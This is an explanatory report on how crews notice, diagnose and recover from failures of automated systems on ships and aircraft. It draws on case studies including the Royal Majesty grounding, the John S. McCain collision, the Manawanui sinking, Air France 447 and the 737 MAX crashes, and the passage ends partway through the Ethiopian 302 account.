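# Learning from failures in safety-critical systems that include digital or autonomous crew members

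## What a digital crew member is and how it can fail

A digital crew member is software that does a job a human member of the crew used to do, alongside the humans who remain. Autopilots fly airliners, steering and lookout systems work on ships' bridges, and driving software runs cars while a person sits behind the wheel or at a desk elsewhere. The operator is the human who works with the software or supervises it, such as a pilot, watchkeeping officer, driver, controller or remote worker.

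When a digital crew member fails, the outcome depends a good deal on what the operator does next. Operators also respond to failures that have not happened, sometimes with disastrous results. Investigators therefore have to establish both what the software did and what the operators believed it was doing.

### From the fighter cockpit to the ship's bridge

An early version of the idea came from the Pilot's Associate programme, which the United States set up in 1985 to build an "electronic crewmember" for combat aircraft. Its designers were thinking mainly of two-seat fighters, and thought that software might eventually replace the person in the second seat. According to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), US Air Force staff presented the idea at two meetings in Britain in April 1987, and both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the pilot and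 the software could really be called a team, and why there should be a pilot at all. Those questions led American, British and West German specialists to hold a workshop in 1988, and others followed in 1990 and 1994.

The software shown in 1990 was narrow: an aid for air-to-air tactics, a program that managed displays, and a mission planner. Participants expected the pilot rather than the software to do the adapting for the near future, because no artificial intelligence of the time truly learned. A British Tornado pilot who arrived sceptical left thinking that an electronic crewmember could save his life by guiding him home when he was short of fuel after an attack.

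By 1994 the organisers had moved on to trust. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Defence Research Agency, 1995) reports that aircrew at that year's workshop would accept an electronic crewmember if it did not surprise them and they stayed in command. In the keynote address, Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force described letting Tornado crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar. He would not have trusted the radar alone, but he trusted it with a pilot who could watch and override it. He also worried that younger pilots had learned to trust the automatics, in some cases above their own judgement, and were unsure how they would react to the unexpected. This is one officer's impression, but it exposes a weakness in his arrangement, which depended on a pilot ready to step in when he thought training was producing pilots who were less ready.

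The same concept has since reached merchant shipping as the "digital crew member". In ABB's *The digital crew member comes of age*, Kalevi Tervo, an engineer at the company, uses the term for any automation that takes over part of a seafarer's work. ABB sells such systems, so the article is partly promotional, but it is fairly cautious. Tervo wants to augment crews and doubts that software and humans are interchangeable. After interviews with seafarers, the research project behind the article added several functions to its simple initial concept. The software was to report its own health to the officer of the watch, who is in charge of the bridge at that hour, and alert the officer when it neared the limits of what it could do.

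In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines an "agent" as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. A control action can be gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting. The degree of automation is how much of that sequence the machine carries out. For example, an autopilot is more automated than an electronic lookout because it acts as well as gathering and analysing information.

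Some researchers distinguish automation from software that behaves more like a colleague. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a pilot's wingman. A pilot's life may depend on either. The autopilot performs a predictable function that the pilot can easily check, but to rely on the drone, the pilot must believe that it will help when needed. In team experiments, an "autonomous teammate" is a digital crew member that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with the humans. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy is partly subjective. The distinction still matters for failures, because an operator who cannot predict what a machine should do next will find it harder to tell when it has done something wrong.

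### What an electronic lookout does and leaves undone

An electronic lookout consists of cameras and software that recognises what the cameras pick up. One current product, the Orca AI SeaPod, sits on top of the bridge and combines day and thermal cameras with a view of up to 360 degrees. It identifies and classifies objects, estimates their distance and displays them on the bridge console, including close or faint targets that do not always show on older equipment. In Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*, a co-founder of the maker says more than 1,200 vessels use its technology.

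Lloyd's Register, which assesses and certifies ships, put an assessor aboard a container ship to evaluate the system over 828 nautical miles, including the Strait of Messina, busy port approaches and open water. The evaluation used precision (the share of reported targets that are really there), recall (the share of real targets that the system reports) and feedback from the crew. Precision and recall are sensible measures of detection, but they don't cover the other things a human lookout does.

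Tervo points out that people on a bridge perform undocumented tasks, use initiative and take responsibility when they need to. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant who worked on the same research project, gives the example of an officer of the watch distracted by a new problem. The human lookout knows the passage plan, the hazards, the forecast and the traffic, notices that the officer is busy, and steps in to maintain the ship's margin of safety, although no procedure lists this task. An electronic lookout responds instantly and very accurately, but it has no expectations or memory beyond what its programmers gave it. Tervo therefore thinks that the usual legal test for new equipment at sea, performance "equivalent or better" than a human's, loses its meaning when applied to one function at a time. A system could pass the test for reporting targets and still leave nobody on the bridge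 to cover for a distracted officer.

Tervo and Owen propose restricting the system to its operational envelope, the set of conditions in which it can do its job as its designers intended. An electronic lookout works best in good weather on the open sea, where little changes and human lookouts grow tired or bored. Tervo thinks the crew could even leave the bridge unattended at such times, subject to conditions that the project left "a little open". But whoever the system calls back to the bridge will arrive knowing less about the situation than someone who had stood the watch.

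Makers also try to win seafarers' confidence by showing that the software behaves like a seafarer. According to Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026), the navigation company Robosys and the Australian Maritime College asked people to pick out the human-planned routes from a set that also included routes planned by Robosys's software. The software's routes fell in the middle of the range, while the human-planned routes were more extreme. This is a fair reason to trust the software's ordinary route planning, but it doesn't show how the software handles a blocked sensor or a lost signal.

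### Five kinds of failure

"Failure" covers several situations, and the operator needs a different response to each. The examples below do not describe particular accidents.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The system stops and says so | An autopilot disconnects and an alarm sounds. |
| The system fails silently, giving wrong output or none without any warning | Salt covers a lookout camera and the screen goes on showing an empty sea. |
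| The system works as designed, but outside its operational envelope | A lookout system meant for clear weather and open water is still on watch when the ship enters a crowded strait in fog. |
| The operator perceives a failure that is not there | An officer turns the wheel, the rudder stays still because another station has the steering, and the officer reports a breakdown. |
| Nobody is sure who has control | Two people at two consoles each think that the other is steering. |

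The IMO code defines failure as an item's loss of the ability to perform its specified function. This covers both a system that stops with a warning and one that fails silently. In the other three situations, every component may be doing what its specification requires while the ship is on course to run aground. An investigator who looks only for a broken part in these situations will find nothing and may then blame the crew by default.

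The code provides a fallback state for ships that leave their operational envelope. A fallback state is a safe condition, chosen in advance, that a system enters when it can no longer do its job. A ship might stop or hold its position; a driverless car might pull over. This works only if something detects that the system is nearing its limit. Human limits are a less useful guide here because, as Tervo remarks, people do not necessarily stay within an envelope, and theirs is harder to define.

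Perceived failures usually involve modes. A mode is a setting that determines what the system does and how it responds to the operator's commands. For example, turning the wheel can move the rudder in one mode and have no effect in another. (The IMO code uses "modes of operation" more broadly, to cover whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board.) An operator who is wrong about the current mode mistakes correct behaviour for a malfunction. Owen refers to naval accidents in which confusion over automated steering led to this mistake. The crew's response is part of the danger, because switching to a backup or another console can change the mode again and leave them even more confused about the system's state.

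Doubt about who has control tends to arise when command passes between human and machine or between two control stations. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that under the new code the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not physically on board. That answers the first question audiences asked in 1987, but it does not settle which of two officers at separate consoles has control of the rudder.

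One accident can involve more than one of these failures. A botched transfer may leave a console without control, its operator may mistake this for a breakdown, and the response may create a real emergency.

### Why the operator gets the hardest part

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the human in such a system is often badly placed to rescue it. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, which removes the easy parts of the job. The operator keeps the hard tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

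Automation also deprives operators of practice. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve well only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation would not have. Yet operators generally have to take over when something is already wrong and unusual action is necessary, so they need more skill than average.

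An operator who has only been watching also lacks a running picture of the present state of the process. Someone in manual control has this picture, which consists of predictions and decisions already taken. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up. The watching operator is "out of the loop" because they no longer take part in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, so they lack the knowledge it supplies. This knowledge is largely situation awareness, which Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch* describes as seeing what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what could follow.

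Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and the paper is an argument with few measurements of its own. It does not show that automated systems are less safe overall. A machine that prevents a hundred small errors may well be worth one badly handled takeover. The argument concerns which dangers remain after automation, and it implies that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible.

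### Notice, diagnose, take control, recover

The operator's response to a failure has four steps. They can overlap, and a bad start makes the later ones harder.

The operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Andrew Moll, chief inspector of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), came to a similar view from collisions at sea. Marine Link quotes him as writing that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if under-stimulated. A long run of good performance makes the problem worse by encouraging automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it has usually been right.

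An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault. It keeps correcting for the fault, which holds the readings steady until the controller runs out of room to correct, and by then the fault may be beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and should monitor for unusual movements in what they control. Alarms help, but someone must notice when the alarm system itself has failed, and too many alarms are also a hazard. On one ship that Ocean Autonomy describes, an alarm sounded every five minutes, and the first officer repeatedly had to leave the lookout position and turn away from the windows to deal with it.

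**Diagnose.** The operator must next work out which kind of failure it is. A perceived failure begins with a mistake at this step, when the operator notices something real, such as a rudder that does not move, but draws the wrong conclusion. Out-of-the-loop operators have little context for judging what they see. They may also be unable to follow the machine's reasoning, because a computer can weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can check in real time. Bainbridge therefore accepted that if a human must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer may have to work more slowly and use methods the human can follow. Explanations can also change what operators do. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied with a route planner twice as often once it displayed its reasons, though compliance is useful only when the planner is right.

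The operator then has to **take control** of the system and use it. The IMO code calls taking over an autonomous or remote function an override. In a return to manual, the operator does by hand the task that the automation has failed to do. The attempt to take over can fail if the operator is using the wrong console or mode. Lack of practice also affects how well the operator uses control once they have it. Bainbridge described experienced plant operators who moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while novices sent it swinging above and below the target. Operators who are out of practice behave more like the novices. They wait to see the effect of each action, and cannot easily tell whether an odd result comes from the original fault or from their own correction.

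**Recover.** Finally, the operator has to bring the system to a safe condition. If shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the machine do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so somebody or something must stabilise it. If a failure develops within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If there is slightly more time, thoroughly rehearsed manual actions can give the operator a few moments to think. But training cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, and written procedures do not cover every case.

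Entering a fallback state does not remove all risk. In the IMO code, a fallback response also includes staying in that state safely and eventually recovering from it. A stopped ship can drift into traffic, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. Some driverless vehicles then use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to requests from the vehicle but does not drive it, and starts with no first-hand knowledge of the scene.

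### How an industry learns from a failure

Learning from such events takes a cycle of five steps: someone reports the event; investigators examine it; they recommend changes; owners, makers or regulators carry out the changes; and someone checks whether they worked. Shipping offers examples of weakness at nearly every step. In *Designing the digital crew member*, Gardner interviewed two master mariners for the Nautical Institute. John Owen complained that mariners still do not report near misses, and Jaquelyn Burton expected them to do so only when they no longer feared prosecution or losing their jobs. Investigations also depend on staff, and MAIB began 2024 with 41 investigations under way while having to absorb a 15% staff cut, according to Maritime Journal's *Fatigue, collisions and understaffed crews*.

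Change is slower still. In IMarEST (2025), a safety consultant proposed that the alarm which checks that a watchkeeper is alert should switch on automatically when a ship leaves port, and expected international agreement on such a measure to take between four and ten years. Miller (1994) described a similar delay in military aviation. People thought the Jaguar aircraft's poorly integrated navigation and attack system had contributed to several fatal accidents, and a more satisfactory version took almost ten years to arrive. The timetable for the voluntary code for autonomous ships includes a period for gathering experience, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives 1 January 2032 as the date for a mandatory version to enter into force. MAIB (2025) publishes the status of its new recommendations and of those still open from earlier years, which can show that somebody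 acted on a recommendation but not whether the action prevented anything.

Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of the cycle. An accident investigation can reconstruct one failure and the crew's response in detail, but cannot show how common either is. Causal analysis can connect the crew's actions to design, training and management, though analysts may disagree about how far back to trace the causes. Incident reports and operating data cover many more events, including some that ended well, but their completeness depends on what people are willing to report and what the equipment can record. Controlled experiments can present the same failure to many operators and change one thing at a time, usually in a simulator, where no lives are at risk. The record of redesigns shows what owners and makers changed and what happened afterwards, but crews, traffic and equipment also change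 over the same years, so the later results may not be due to the redesign.

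## Ship accidents in which the crew misjudged what was steering

The cruise ship Royal Majesty, the US destroyer John S. McCain and the New Zealand survey ship Manawanui all had accidents while their steering gear was working. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted the autopilot without noticing that it had lost its satellite position. The crews of the two naval ships thought their controls had failed, but the John S. McCain was being steered from another console and the Manawanui by its autopilot.

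### Royal Majesty (1995)

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current, using positions from a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a nautical mile. This account comes from *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

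Soon afterwards, the GPS antenna cable separated at its connector. An automatic log of course and speed recorded a brief interruption at 12:52 and then false courses continuously from about 13:12. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from an earlier position, its heading and its speed. This method does not detect sideways drift caused by wind or current.

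The receiver chirped for one second, displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR", and marked its data as invalid. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer normally sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The autopilot's software did not check for the invalid marking. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that other equipment would check for it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not expected a device that identified itself as GPS to send anything but satellite positions. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should have programmed the check, because the company claimed to be compatible with the data standard that included the marking.

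The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Poor reception had usually set it off in the past. This time both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed while the ship drifted west-southwest. The officers also plotted a position on the chart every hour, but copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error.

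On the evening of 10 June the crew had several chances to discover the mistake. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, well to the west. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, probably on radio towers on Nantucket Island, but he took no action. He never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it because, he later explained, he had checked the GPS and was on track. He also took no action when the lookouts then reported blue and white water dead ahead.

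At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, saw on radar that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship hit a shoal at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. It was 17 miles from its intended track, about 33 hours after it had lost satellite data for good. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

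### John S. McCain (2017)

The John S. McCain had touch-screen control stations. Sailors steered from the helm station on the bridge and could transfer control of the throttles to a second bridge station, the lee helm. They could also steer from a compartment called aft steering.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. Its steering was in backup manual mode, which let another station take control without the helmsman's agreement. Paradies (2017), writing for the accident-analysis company TapRooT, quotes the US Navy's report that in this mode the "offer of control existed at all the other control stations". The ship usually steered in backup manual mode, according to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis on a personal blog.

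The crew meant to transfer the throttles to the lee helm and keep the steering at the helm, but the steering was transferred too. Soule notes that investigators could not establish who had transferred it, since the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch both said they were transferring thrust. According to Naval Safety Command, the US Navy's safety organisation, the helmsman realised that he no longer controlled the rudder and reported a loss of steering, and the ship began turning slowly to port. He was right about his own console, but the ship could still be steered from the lee helm.

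When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman pulled back the throttle for the port propeller shaft. Because the two throttles were not "ganged", or linked to move together, only that shaft slowed. The faster starboard propeller pushed the bow to port more quickly.

About three minutes after the helmsman's report, aft steering took control, also in backup manual mode, and the lee helm matched the speeds of the two shafts. By then it was too late to avoid the tanker, and the ships collided at 05:24. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. gCaptain's *NTSB Points to Navy Failures in John S. McCain Accident Report* (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that the perceived loss of steering, the uneven thrust and a port rudder command from aft steering together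 caused the collision.

The crew had little preparation for transferring helm and engine control between stations, the operation that went wrong. Soule writes that the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate such a transfer. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust between two stations in backup mode.

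### HMNZS Manawanui (2024)

The Manawanui steered with azimuth thrusters, propeller units under the hull that swivel to direct their thrust. When the ship was "in hand", or under manual control, the thrusters followed the bridge controls. In autopilot, they kept the ship on the selected heading, and an officer who tried to turn with the thruster controls got no response.

On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying back and forth across a small area of uncharted water near a reef off Samoa. The times in the table come from the ship's voyage data recorder, as reported in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*. The Court used the thrusters' movements to work out when the autopilot was on.

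| Time | What the ship did | What the crew believed or tried |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship went into autopilot on a heading of 340°, towards land. | Within half a minute the officer of the watch and his supervisor were discussing machinery breakdown drills. |
| 18:14:47 | The thrusters did not follow a command to turn to starboard. | The officer was starting a planned turn. |
| 18:15:57 | The heading stayed at 340°. | After increasing the power, he reported "no steering to starboard". |
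| 18:16:43 | The thrusters went on pushing the ship ahead. | He ordered them astern at 80% power, and soon at 100%. |
| 18:17:20 | The ship was gaining speed. | The captain arrived and heard that it would not stop, even with full power astern. |
| 18:17:59 | The ship struck the reef at about 10.7 knots. | The captain told the officer to turn instead of going astern. |
| 18:19:58 | The thrusters did not respond. | Someone reported selecting the backup controls. |
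| 18:27:40 | The autopilot was off and full control returned. | Somebody had just asked about taking the ship out of "auto". A voice then said, "it was in auto and I didn't realise". |

The thrusters appear to have increased power without changing direction, so the attempt to stop the ship drove it faster towards the reef. After regaining control, the crew could not free the ship. All 75 people on board abandoned it and survived. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

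At about 18:15 the ship was around half a nautical mile south of the reef, moving at about 6 knots. At that speed it would have reached the reef in five minutes, but it struck after about three. To cover the distance in three minutes it would have needed to average 10 knots, yet it started at about 6 knots and was doing only about 10.7 at the end.

The mismatch is small enough to be rounding, since the starting time, distance and speed are all approximate. If the speed rose evenly from 6 to 10.7 knots over three minutes, the ship travelled about 0.4 miles. At a steady 6 knots, that distance would have taken about four minutes, so the added power left the crew with roughly one minute less.

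According to the recorder, whose times are more exact, the first grounding came 3 minutes 12 seconds after the first ignored command and 2 minutes 2 seconds after the officer first reported the problem aloud. The captain had 39 seconds on the bridge before impact. The crew had less time to find the cause than these figures suggest, because the ship also needed time to turn. Full control returned 9 minutes 41 seconds after the first grounding.

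The Court's final report named three direct causes. First, the ship was heading towards land. Second, the crew no longer realised it was in autopilot and tried to turn it with controls that worked only in manual control. Third, they then wrongly concluded that the thrusters had failed and did not follow the emergency card for a thruster control failure. The card's first instruction was to switch from autopilot to manual control, and the next, if that did not work, was to take all thrust off the affected thruster.

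The report also lists twelve contributing factors, which the Court defined as factors that made the accident more likely:

- training and experience
- military hydrographic planning, meaning the planning of surveys
- orders, instructions and procedures
- operational risk management
- force generation, the trials and exercises that make a ship ready for its tasks
- operational release, the formal approval for a ship to perform a task
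- supervision
- violations of existing orders
- haste
- leadership
- distraction or interruption
- hollowness, the navy's word for gaps in its workforce

Neither the captain nor the supervising officer held the required endorsement to operate this ship. The officer of the watch held one, but the Court decided that he had not completed the courses required for it. The person in charge of the survey was doing that job for the first time and was not qualified to plan it. The Court found no evidence that the navy had ever approved the ship for surveying. Drills in handling engineering failures were scheduled for that morning but did not take place because the ship was too close to the reef.

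### Which step failed on each ship

The second officer of the Royal Majesty recognised too late that something was wrong. He took manual control at once, but he had about five minutes left before the ship ran aground and did not know where he was. The lookouts had reported the lights and the discoloured water, but their reports had no effect because the officer gave more weight to the electronic map.

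Comparing GPS with Loran-C would have exposed the error. Loran-C showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was roughly steady, the gap by then should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

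The depth alarm could also have warned the crew. They normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, the harbour setting. At the normal setting, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The McCain's helmsman noticed the problem promptly, but the bridge team misdiagnosed it. They needed to check which station had the steering, starting with the lee helm. They took control at aft steering without knowing this, which gave them a working rudder but did not explain what had happened. Meanwhile, the throttle error was making the turn worse. The team also failed to follow the emergency procedure for loss of steering, which required them to warn nearby ships. A warning could have given the tanker's crew a reason to act.

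The Manawanui's officer of the watch also misdiagnosed what he had noticed. Checking whether the autopilot was on would have revealed the actual problem. The crew did not need the right diagnosis, because the first step on the card for a failed thruster would also have fixed the problem of an autopilot left on. A well-chosen first action can therefore protect a crew who are wrong about the fault, provided they remember to take it under pressure.

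According to the Court's reconstruction, the ship had made two turns in hand steering during the ten minutes before the fatal one and had gone back into autopilot after each. The people on the bridge evidently knew how to change modes, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain the mistake. A display that is hard to overlook might do more than extra classroom training to prevent a crew from forgetting which mode the ship is in.

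### Human error and design

The NTSB found that the Royal Majesty probably grounded because of overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately, defects in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The officers had learned the system on the job, mostly in normal conditions, and had little preparation for a malfunction. The NTSB thought they should not have relied on the position alarm alone, even though they probably did not know its limitation. It concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited the people using it.

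The NTSB found that the probable cause of the McCain collision was a lack of effective oversight by the US Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. The bridge team's errors and the use of backup manual mode were contributing causes. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's criticism that a touch screen lacks the feel and visible position of a mechanical lever, which help operators confirm what they have done. The NTSB concluded that the design made the crew's errors more likely, but it did not name the screens as the probable cause, so Riviera's headline goes further than the NTSB did. The Navy later decided to return to physical controls, as Professional Mariner reports.

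The New Zealand inquiry put more weight on people and organisation. When the interim findings came out in November 2024, the Chief of Navy said that human error was the cause and that a separate disciplinary process would have to follow (New Zealand Defence Force, *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*). The final report, in April 2025, still gave a series of human errors as the direct cause, but added failings in training, planning and management. The Court declined to look for a single "root cause" because it thought this would hide how several factors interact. The Chief of Navy described a gap between "work as imagined and work as done" (New Zealand Defence Force, *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa*, 2025) and accepted all the recommendations (New Zealand Defence Force, *Assembling Authority Comments*,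 2026).

The published recommendations include no change to the bridge controls. The Court found no evidence of a steering or control failure, but with the autopilot on, an officer could order full power astern while the thrusters drove the ship ahead. The NTSB examined design problems of this kind on the other two ships, and the recorder data are good reason to examine them on this ship too.

Investigators can also reach different conclusions about the same accident. Singapore's transport ministry, which investigated the McCain collision separately, blamed a series of missteps by the destroyer's crew and insufficient action by the tanker's crew, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's oversight. The two findings are compatible, but they suggest different remedies, and one collision is not enough evidence to tell which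 would save more lives.

A report on one accident cannot show how other crews coped with the same equipment. The McCain's bridge system had operated for years without a major incident, according to a ProPublica article on gCaptain. The fault may have been rare, or other crews may have run into it and corrected it before anyone was hurt. Accident investigators do not see such recoveries, so they cannot tell what usually helps a crew catch the mistake in time.

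## Aircraft accidents and incidents involving flight-control software

Airliners record the pilots' control inputs, the aircraft's movements and cockpit conversation, so investigators can often follow a crew's response second by second. The software in these cases went wrong in different ways. On Air France 447, it suddenly returned control to the pilots. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights and two Airbus flights, it moved the controls in response to false or corrupted data. Over Colorado in 2025, an emergency landing system took over from two pilots who could still fly the aircraft.

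### Air France 447 (2009)

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. At about 02:00 the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547.

Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The flight-control computers also switched from their usual mode, "normal law", which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep for the wings to produce enough lift. A pilot reduces this angle by lowering the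 nose.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved his sidestick left to correct this but also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings and were in alternate law. He read out messages from the monitoring display, none of which clearly explained that the airspeed readings disagreed. He also saw that they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

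A continuous stall warning began at 02:10:51. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, and neither pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned at about 02:11:42, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The recordings end at 02:14:28, 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody on board survived.

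In the original fault, the left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. The pilot not flying prolonged the fault on the right unintentionally by switching to another data source just as the first was about to recover.

The stall warning then became misleading. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

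Investigators suggested several reasons why the crew did not recognise the stall:

- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and may have made that warning harder to pick out.
- The flight director, a set of bars on the display that guides the pilot's inputs, vanished and reappeared, at times calling for the nose to go up.
- The pilot flying may have thought that they were going too fast, because the co-pilots' training had associated shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall.

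These explanations are partly inference. The recorder did not store what the right-hand display showed, so nobody can be sure what the pilot flying saw.

The crew could have kept the aircraft under control without understanding the fault by following the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to set a suitable pitch and thrust. The emergency card on the Manawanui would similarly have helped a crew with the wrong diagnosis. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure, although both had practised it in a simulator within the previous year. That practice was not at high altitude and did not include the stream of messages they faced that night.

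Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before and had also failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but had stayed close to their flight paths. Air France, Airbus and the authorities believed the risk was under control because the procedure existed. They did not notice that pilots were not using it, because the earlier crews had recovered.

### One sensor and repeated nose-down trim: the 737 MAX accidents

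Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column.

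The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor MCAS used on that flight was faulty, and the pilots did not know that MCAS existed, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), investigators found that a repair company, Xtra, had miscalibrated it and that the airline's mechanic had missed the error after installing it. Xtra disputed separate findings against it by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

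After the accident, regulators ordered airlines to give their pilots Boeing's instructions on what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that they did not require formal training. Ethiopian 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi four months later, on 10 March 2019.

The left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed soon after take-off. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, used the accident reports to reconstruct what followed. The left sensor's reading reached 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The captain's control column began to shake, the standard stall warning, and kept shaking until the crash. A general caution light and an anti-ice light came on, and the captain's instruments disagreed with the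 first officer's. Radio calls from air traffic control added to the distractions. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed could have pointed to the real fault, but none appeared.

The stall warning and MCAS both used the false reading, so they appeared to confirm each other. The Royal Majesty's two position readings had agreed for a similar reason. A pilot who believed the stall warning, a shaking control column, would have lowered the nose, as MCAS was about to do.

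The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. MCAS did not operate while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot soon disconnected by itself.

1. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain used the electric trim switch to raise it for two seconds, which was too little to undo the movement.
2. A few seconds later MCAS started again. This time the captain trimmed up for nine seconds and interrupted it. The first officer suggested cutting off power to the trim motor, and the captain agreed.
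3. MCAS commanded more nose-down trim, but with the power off the stabiliser did not move. The pilots tried to raise the nose by turning the manual trim wheel and could not.
4. They switched the power back on, and the captain made two short nose-up inputs. MCAS then activated a fourth time and put the aircraft into a dive from which it did not recover. All 157 people on board died.

The trim switch interrupted MCAS only temporarily, because MCAS could start again a few seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor was still reading high. A stabiliser that stops and starts is also harder to recognise as a runaway than one that keeps moving.

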